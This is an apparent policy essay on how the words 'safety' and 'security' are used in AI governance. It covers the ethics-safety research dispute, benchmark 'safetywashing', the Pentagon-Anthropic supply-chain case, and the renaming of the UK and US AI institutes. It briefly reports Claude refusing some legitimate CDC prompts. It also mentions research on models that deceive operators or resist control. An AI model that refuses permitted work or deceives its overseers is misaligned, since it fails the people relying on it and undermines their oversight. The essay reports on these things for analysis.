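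The tasks Biden assigned in his executive order show more clearly what "safety" meant in practice. Under the heading of safety and security, he told NIST to work on tests of harmful capabilities, giving cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples, and told the Department of Energy to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Work under that heading would have been mostly about catastrophic risk and national security, regardless of the aims stated in the order's purpose section.

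Vice President Kamala Harris gave "safety" its broadest meaning on 1 November, in a speech timed to coincide with the summit. She called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, noted that the speech acknowledged present harms but worried that it tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

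### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Chen's unease is part of an older dispute between two research fields. *AI ethics* studies discrimination, privacy and accountability, mostly in systems already in use, and produces much of the evidence the rights camp uses. The field called *AI safety* studies how to understand and control highly capable systems, and many of its members belong to the catastrophic-risk camp.

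The case for ethics begins with harms that researchers have documented. Silva cites face-analysis software that makes more errors on some groups than on others, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. People can measure such harms and check whether a remedy works, which nobody can do with an extinction. Money, talent and political attention are limited, so work on speculative disasters delays help for people who are already being harmed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Silva adds that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. A harm can devastate Black communities without threatening the species, and a field that reserves the word for threats to the species has made a moral choice, even if it presents the choice as technical.

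Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) avoids ranking the two kinds of harm. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that handled harms from current systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit "current and potential dangers". If they are right, even someone who cares only about future catastrophes should want social scientists involved.

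People who give catastrophe priority point to its scale and finality. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, called the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The argument assumes that the danger is more than negligible and that work done now can reduce it. For someone who accepts both assumptions, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal, because there would be no later chance to correct the mistake.

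Safety researchers also have practical reasons to keep the word narrow. Engineers often find it hard to turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the scoping argument. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called it absurd to use one term for both threats to civilisation and the number of women in headscarves in generated pictures of mechanics. He chose an example that makes the other side look trivial, and a biased medical algorithm would have been harder to dismiss. But the worry behind his objection is serious, because if "safety" covers every harm, an agency can fulfil a duty to work on safety without ever testing whether a model will give help with a pathogen.

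Some of the arguments prove less than the people making them hope. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts how critics accused signatories of the 2023 letters on a pause and on extinction of trying to shut out competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics. Neither a signatory's motives nor an idea's origins can settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Tegmark's argument could show that extinction should come first, but not that discrimination falls outside safety.

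The distraction argument also depends on whether catastrophe research has grown at the expense of ethics research, which people seldom check. In Silva's count of papers at ten leading conferences, ethics kept a share of 5 to 7 percent from 2020 to 2025, while safety grew from almost nothing. That doesn't look like displacement, although ethics had slipped to 4.2 percent at the general machine-learning and language conferences by 2025. Paper counts are also a poor guide to money and ministers' time, which the argument is mostly about.

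One reply to both sides is that they already share problems, methods and institutions. Ethics researchers want automated decisions that affected people can understand, and safety researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Both need to understand opaque systems, and Roytburg and Miller suggest that the safety field's tools for examining models could also be used to audit them for bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that both fields are concerned about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance, and recommend that they collaborate on shared problems without merging their communities or philosophies. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes joint topics for the same reason. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now brings researchers from both fields to one conference.

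In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and propose a single field of AI safety that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They think this definition explains why such different projects belong together, and that it would reduce harm overall by giving bias researchers a voice in political conversations about safety. The definition still excludes questions of legitimacy, such as whether a company has any right to hold power over people even if it harms nobody.

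They want funders to judge each project on its merits instead of by its field. This is sensible, but it shifts the dispute from what counts as safety to what to fund. Two officials who accept the wide definition could still disagree about whether a limited budget should go to virology or to hiring software, and even with a shared method for looking inside models, they would still have to decide which harm to look for.

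### What researchers study under the name

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out what peer-reviewed safety research is about. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on malevolent superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and covers much more than existential risk.

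This result is partly due to how the review searched for papers. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brought in a lot of work on messy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most preprints and the online forums where people worried about extinction often publish.

Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract, defining "safety" as work on highly capable systems and on misuse, misalignment or loss of control. Work on the reliability of ordinary models went into a different class, so much of the work in the earlier review would not have counted as safety. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent, and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent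 of ethics abstracts, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Silva's rules for classifying papers widen the gap because they did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people and, as Silva concedes, assigned most papers on social bias in language models to ethics by definition. Yet only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Safety research at these conferences is therefore mostly technical work on models, which could serve either side's aims, although companies and government institutes publish much of their dangerous-capability testing elsewhere.

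Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. Only pairs with one researcher from each field were counted in a second measure, which found that 16.9 percent were connected within five links, compared with 21.5 percent when field labels were assigned at random.

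Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because they depend on a few people. The 5 percent of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But with random labels the figure was still 86.4 percent, so the concentration mostly reflects how scientists collaborate in general. They also classed 51 percent of the repeat authors as "mixed", which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities. The separation is real, but probably milder than the word "schism" suggests.

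In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. The model placed 95.4 percent under "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 papers acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields and 32 were openly hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but not mentioning the other field is weak evidence of that, because someone who writes about noisy images may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination.

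The fields also differ over what counts as evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people produce useful evidence about AI's harms, but the technical researchers valued such studies less and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose members have chosen to join a group that spans both fields, so the divide may be wider among other researchers. In Silva's data, about 1 percent of safety papers used studies of people, compared with roughly 10 percent of ethics papers.

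### Safetywashing

A company that can choose what "safety" means can also choose a measure on which its product does well. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested how easy this was. They use the title term to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for general abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction *PC*₁ along which the models differed most. This direction accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The capabilities score of model *i* was (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ,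 a weighted sum of its rescaled scores. They compared the ranking of the models by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings match exactly, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
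| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

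Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could train a larger model, report better scores for ethics and truthfulness, and not mention that the model also knew more about pathogens. Tests of bias mostly had weak correlations with capability, while tests of "alignment", a central topic of the safety field, had strong ones. In a real example that Ren and colleagues found, Google DeepMind had reported results on the unambiguous half of BBQ as a safety measure, although that half mainly tests reading comprehension and had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

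A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give less false medical advice, their users are safer. Ren and colleagues argued that this progress would come anyway, so safety researchers should focus on problems that persist or get worse as capability grows. Their figures come from 26 models far weaker than current ones, and the correlations may have changed since.

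Later researchers used the same method and had the same suspicion. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used the audit as a template for checking academic claims about what AI can do. It also described a separate review of 445 benchmarks, which made eight recommendations for better design. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks the designers had specified in advance, and 79 percent relied on simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for the dividing lines.

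The engineers' definition of risk needs both probability and severity, and a pass rate measures neither. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. The model let through about twice the share of hateful requests, and such requests were nearly three times as common in a large sample of real conversations. They therefore estimate that a hateful request would get past the model about six times as often as one about self-harm. The benchmark also doesn't measure which of the two does more damage.

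## What "security" covers, and the renaming of the UK institute

"Security" usually implies an opponent. A bridge that might fall down in a gale is unsafe, but we would call it insecure only if an enemy could easily blow it up. "Security" therefore leaves out pure accidents that "safety" covers, such as the office robot's wet mop. It still has at least four meanings in AI policy, because people have different opponents in mind and want to protect different things from them.

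### Four contents

Computer specialists mostly use "security" to mean protecting a model from thieves and saboteurs. *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) contains a parliamentary statement on the "cyber security of AI" by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's *weights*, the numbers that open-weight developers publish, because anyone with a copy can try to remove the model's restrictions. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warns that adversaries can also extract sensitive training data.

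Governments also use "security" to mean stopping criminals and hostile states from using AI. These attackers don't need to steal the AI, because they may be ordinary customers. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes attackers who imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million, and state-sponsored hackers who use AI to write malicious code. This meaning also covers AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. The usual defences are testing what a model can help people do, training it to refuse certain requests, and police work.

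For others, a country is secure if it has better AI than its rivals. Kyle ended the same speech by calling on the democratic world to rally "to maintain our leadership in AI". A rival could threaten this kind of security by getting ahead, without attacking anyone. The remedies are also different: support for domestic companies, fast adoption by the armed forces and few obstacles to new products.

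Finally, a government that depends on a supplier wants to be sure that the product will work when needed, and that nobody can use it to spy on officials or switch it off. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude information technology that poses these risks. A similar law covers defence systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found only one publicly reported use of either law before 2026.

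These aims can conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, a defence ministry can keep its own copy, which the company can't alter or switch off. That gives the ministry control, but criminals can get the weights too. If the company keeps the weights private and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, misuse becomes harder, but the model may also refuse officials who have good reason to ask.

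This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought the company had been malicious or even careless. But the episode came up again in a much larger dispute, in which the government argued that Anthropic's restrictions were themselves a threat to national security.

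### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to do many things that its other customers could not, including conducting offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

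In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

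Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would treat Claude as essential, even though the designation would treat it as too risky to keep. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude created a significant supply-chain risk.

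The department's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter the model's weights and guardrails. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

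Hegseth had acted under both supply-chain laws, and the challenges under each went to a different court. Anthropic won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September.

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, were the first to hear the Washington case, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) two of them upheld the exclusion. The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to, among other things, deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this definition requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

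Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't keep using an old one forever. He also pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate acts of subversion and deception. In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

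The majority is right that motive matters little to an officer whose software stops working halfway through an operation. But every developer shapes its model through training, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. The ability to influence a model therefore doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Anthropic differed from them because it had openly refused two uses.

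The same ability also looks like a safeguard to anyone worried about misuse, because a developer that couldn't influence its model's behaviour couldn't train it to refuse a request for help with a biological weapon. In the commercial version, Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, monitors it for harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The California court called these measures "three layers of protection", while the D.C. Circuit, which also counted three, called them "restrictions".

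In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the monitoring in the military version of Claude couldn't affect the model's behaviour and that Anthropic couldn't see the results. The two prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. According to Lin, the government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had back-door access to deployed systems. Its remaining reason was that it couldn't trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had said in the press.

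Lin therefore concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She found the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but not that it could punish one for criticism.

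The D.C. Circuit's majority treated much the same events as a failed contract negotiation. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy. But the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it work throughout 2025. The department acted against Anthropic only when the company turned down the contract term. Henderson didn't reach this question, because she thought the 2018 Act hadn't authorised the exclusion.

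The two rulings don't formally contradict each other on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law in the California case covers what "an adversary" may do to a system, which is narrower than "any person", the wording of the law in the D.C. case. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. So the same company, with the same model and two prohibitions, is a supply-chain risk under one security law but not the other.

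On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

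The case also split the national-security camp. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, as well as from the American Civil Liberties Union and several technology trade associations. These groups would want very different things from an AI security law, but they could agree here because they only had to oppose one decision.

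### The British remit in 2023

The UK institute that now has "security" in its name began with a much wider remit. Announcing it in 2023, the government promised to examine "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" risk that humanity might lose control of AI completely. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, used much the same words. On the day the institute launched, the technology secretary described its mission to a House of Lords committee in terms that could include almost anything: "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

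By February 2024 the institute had settled on four areas for pre-release tests. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, listed them as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute had about two dozen researchers by then. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, according to an AI Safety Institute progress report.

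Societal impacts included bias, among other concerns. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute examined how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services, and invited grant applications on these topics. The government's fund for research into AI risks began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

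### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name, "AI Security Institute", on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials. He said the name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He described its staff as scientists studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might "undermine human control". He said they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" or looking into freedom of speech.

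In the speech, Kyle used "security" for nearly everything except protecting models from theft. Besides weapons, crime and national leadership in AI, he discussed the danger that a system might act against human wishes without a criminal or foreign state directing it. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must "be avoided at all costs". This is the central worry of the catastrophic-risk camp, but Kyle included it under "security", the word the national-security camp preferred. He also reassured the industry-growth camp that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access".

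Some of the work was new, including a criminal misuse team that would study crime with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was how to prevent people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, after reports of such material online had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and help lead the testing of models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights. Kyle said the government couldn't discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

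The press soon interpreted the new name in different ways. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took it to mean cybersecurity, although the article also mentioned fraud and chemical weapons. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", but the Munich speech contradicts this. Either mistake is easy to make from the new name alone.

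Meyer also thought that Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration. The timing fits, since earlier that week both countries had refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government gave its own reasons for not signing, including a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance. But nothing Kyle said in Munich shows that he chose the name to please the administration, and the American institute kept "safety" in its name for almost four more months.

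### Two official claims

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* included both of the claims that caused trouble. It said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a few paragraphs later it quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that its focus had been on security "from the start".

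The Ada Lovelace Institute objected at once. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, which quotes him more fully, he called protection from national-security risks "an essential duty of any government", but said somebody still had to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment.

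Khlaaf of AI Now made a different objection. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the weaknesses of AI models in defence systems, but feared that officials would give the models superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. This explains why she wanted a clear separation, but it doesn't prove that the tests were compromised, because the partnership was with another government unit and concerned public services and scientific research.

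On 24 February, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) addressed the complaint about bias. He said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Other parts of his department were handling bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and its work on "AI assurance", which aims to help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. Both documents again mentioned risks that might come "from the models themselves".

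This reply is only partly convincing. The Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in October 2023, before the institute itself, with up to £400,000 of government money for companies and other organisations, so it wasn't a replacement for anything the institute gave up. Paying a firm to make its hiring software fairer also doesn't show whether a new frontier model treats men and women differently, and neither programme gave a government laboratory the task of finding out.

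Both official claims can be true if "the work" means the institute's main programme and "not focus on" means "not concentrate on". Kyle's wording allows this reading. A team can measure whether a chatbot gives poorer advice to women without "deciding what counts as bias", and work that "doesn't centre on" discrimination can still include some research on it. But on that reading, the government had already failed to give bias the place that Sunak's remit promised. If bias had been a real part of the programme and the institute stopped studying it, the work did change.

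### What changed

The institute's later activities help to settle the question.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of models before and after release | Continued, with closer links to defence and intelligence bodies |
| Crime | Within the remit, but no dedicated team | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Named in the remit; tests of autonomous systems | Continued, with a new fund for alignment research |
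| Societal impacts | A research director and grants | Continued, mainly on persuasion, emotional reliance and resilience |
| Bias | Named in the remit; included in a call for grants | Outside the declared focus |
| Staff | About two dozen researchers in February 2024 | More than a hundred technical staff |

The institute did more work on loss of control after the renaming. Its research agenda of May 2025 included autonomous systems, methods for controlling AI that might resist its operators, and *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. This is nearly twice the £8.5 million planned for the earlier grants on AI risks, although the funds had different purposes and the new one included partners' money. People who feared that "security" would displace the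 catastrophic-risk camp's main concern were wrong, at least about the institute's research.

Meyer's report that the institute had stopped watching societal risks also turned out to be too strong, because the 2025 agenda had sections on human influence and societal resilience. Later that year, Summerfield and other researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with them. This subject is close to misinformation, which Sunak's government had wanted the institute to study. It also fits the new name fairly well, because an enemy could use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election.

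It is harder to present discrimination as a security issue. When a hiring program marks women down, there is usually no enemy, and the employer may not know about it. Of the subjects named in 2023, discrimination is the one the government clearly dropped from the institute's declared priorities. Some staff may still come across bias during other work, but a civil rights group that asks for a bias audit can no longer rely on the institute's remit, and ministers can point to Kyle's letter in response.

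Most of the institute's work survived the renaming. The government added a team on crime, strengthened links with defence and intelligence bodies, and expanded research on alignment, so "won't change" was an exaggeration even apart from the removal of bias as a topic. For the catastrophic-risk camp, mostly the name changed, but the rights and fairness camp had real grounds to see the institute's scope as narrower. Even so, the change perhaps affected what the institute had promised more than what it had done.

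The institute's current mission is broader than its name suggests. The AI Security Institute, which the government now lists under the Cabinet Office instead of Kyle's old department, says it exists to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That sentence doesn't contain the word "security", and a future minister could ask the institute to test models for bias without changing its mission.

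## The US institute's two new names and the order to say "super intelligence"

The US Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, less than four months after the British government did the same. In autumn 2026 it removed "AI" as well. The first change came with a list of tasks, so the institute's old and new work can be compared. The second followed a presidential order about vocabulary and left the tasks mostly unchanged. Between the two changes, the institute lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, which probably mattered more than either name.

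### The institute under Biden

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the institute in November 2023. She gave it the broad job of supporting standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and helping researchers study both new risks and known harms.

In practice, the institute soon concentrated on frontier models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for companies willing to let officials test their models. He told it to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. A month later the American and British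 institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, but not discrimination.

The rights and fairness camp had more of a place in the institute's research consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, but it lost much of that place before the institute changed its name. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent members a new cooperation agreement. In the old agreement, NIST had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by sex, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it dropped all three phrases and the mention of labelling synthetic content. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and asked one working group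 for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in the world.

The new agreement kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. In the old agreement it meant that a model treated groups of people differently, whereas ideological bias is a political slant in a model's answers. A researcher could remove all political slant from a chatbot without learning whether it gives women worse career advice. The British government announced its own move away from work on bias in a speech and a press release, so the Ada Lovelace Institute could object the same day. The American change came in an agreement between NIST and its partners, and civil rights groups outside the consortium might never have heard of it if someone hadn't leaked it to a journalist.

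### Lutnick's six tasks

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the center, most of which have some precedent under Biden.

| Task in June 2025 | Before 2025 | Inherited or new |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models | Inherited, but about "security" |
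| Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tests for the same risks | Inherited |
| Assessment of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and international competition | Not among its announced tasks | New |
| A search for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not among its announced tasks | New |
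| Joint work on evaluation with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A task force with several of the same agencies | Inherited |
| Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation, and American dominance of international standards | Leadership of an international network of safety institutes | An old role with a new aim |

When Lutnick presented the change, he complained about censorship and regulation and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the old institute couldn't limit anyone, because companies could decline its agreements and ignore its guidance. Biden's 2023 executive order did impose some reporting duties on developers, but Trump had already revoked it. The new institute also relies on voluntary testing, so a developer that expects a bad result can still refuse the test.

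For its second task, the institute is to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks", a qualification that could prove important. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had also included models that act maliciously on their own, which is close to the catastrophic-risk camp's worry about losing control. Lutnick didn't mention this, but he introduced his examples with "such as", so the list isn't exhaustive. A director who wanted to study loss of control could argue that an experiment in which a model deceives its operators demonstrates a risk. A reluctant director could answer that nothing has been demonstrated, because no AI system has yet escaped for good. British officials would find that answer much harder to give, because Peter Kyle named loss of control as a danger in his Munich speech.

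The third and fourth tasks added the kinds of test that the national-security camp favours most, and led to the institute's later reports on Chinese models. They also helped the industry-growth camp, because a finding that a Chinese model trails its American competitors, or may contain a back door, is useful to an American company competing for the same customer.

The last task changed the purpose of the institute's existing international work. In November 2024 it had hosted the first meeting of the network of safety institutes in San Francisco, where governments discussed how to test models in compatible ways. Under Lutnick it was to represent American interests abroad by resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A body that measures risk can do this honestly, for example by showing that a foreign rule addresses a danger that doesn't exist. This is harder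 when its own tests find a danger that a foreign government wants to regulate, because publishing the result would help that government in the negotiation.

### Did the mission change?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the institute's core mission had continued, and there is a good case for that view. The institute stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements, its tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and its joint work with other agencies. The testing it had published before the change was already about national security. People who mainly wanted the government to check new models for dangerous biological knowledge still had an institute to do it, under a different name.

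Other observers thought the priorities had changed, and the task list also supports that view. Two tasks were new, a third had a new aim, and all three concerned America's position relative to other countries. With a budget of $10 million a year, the institute can't add such work without taking staff from something else.

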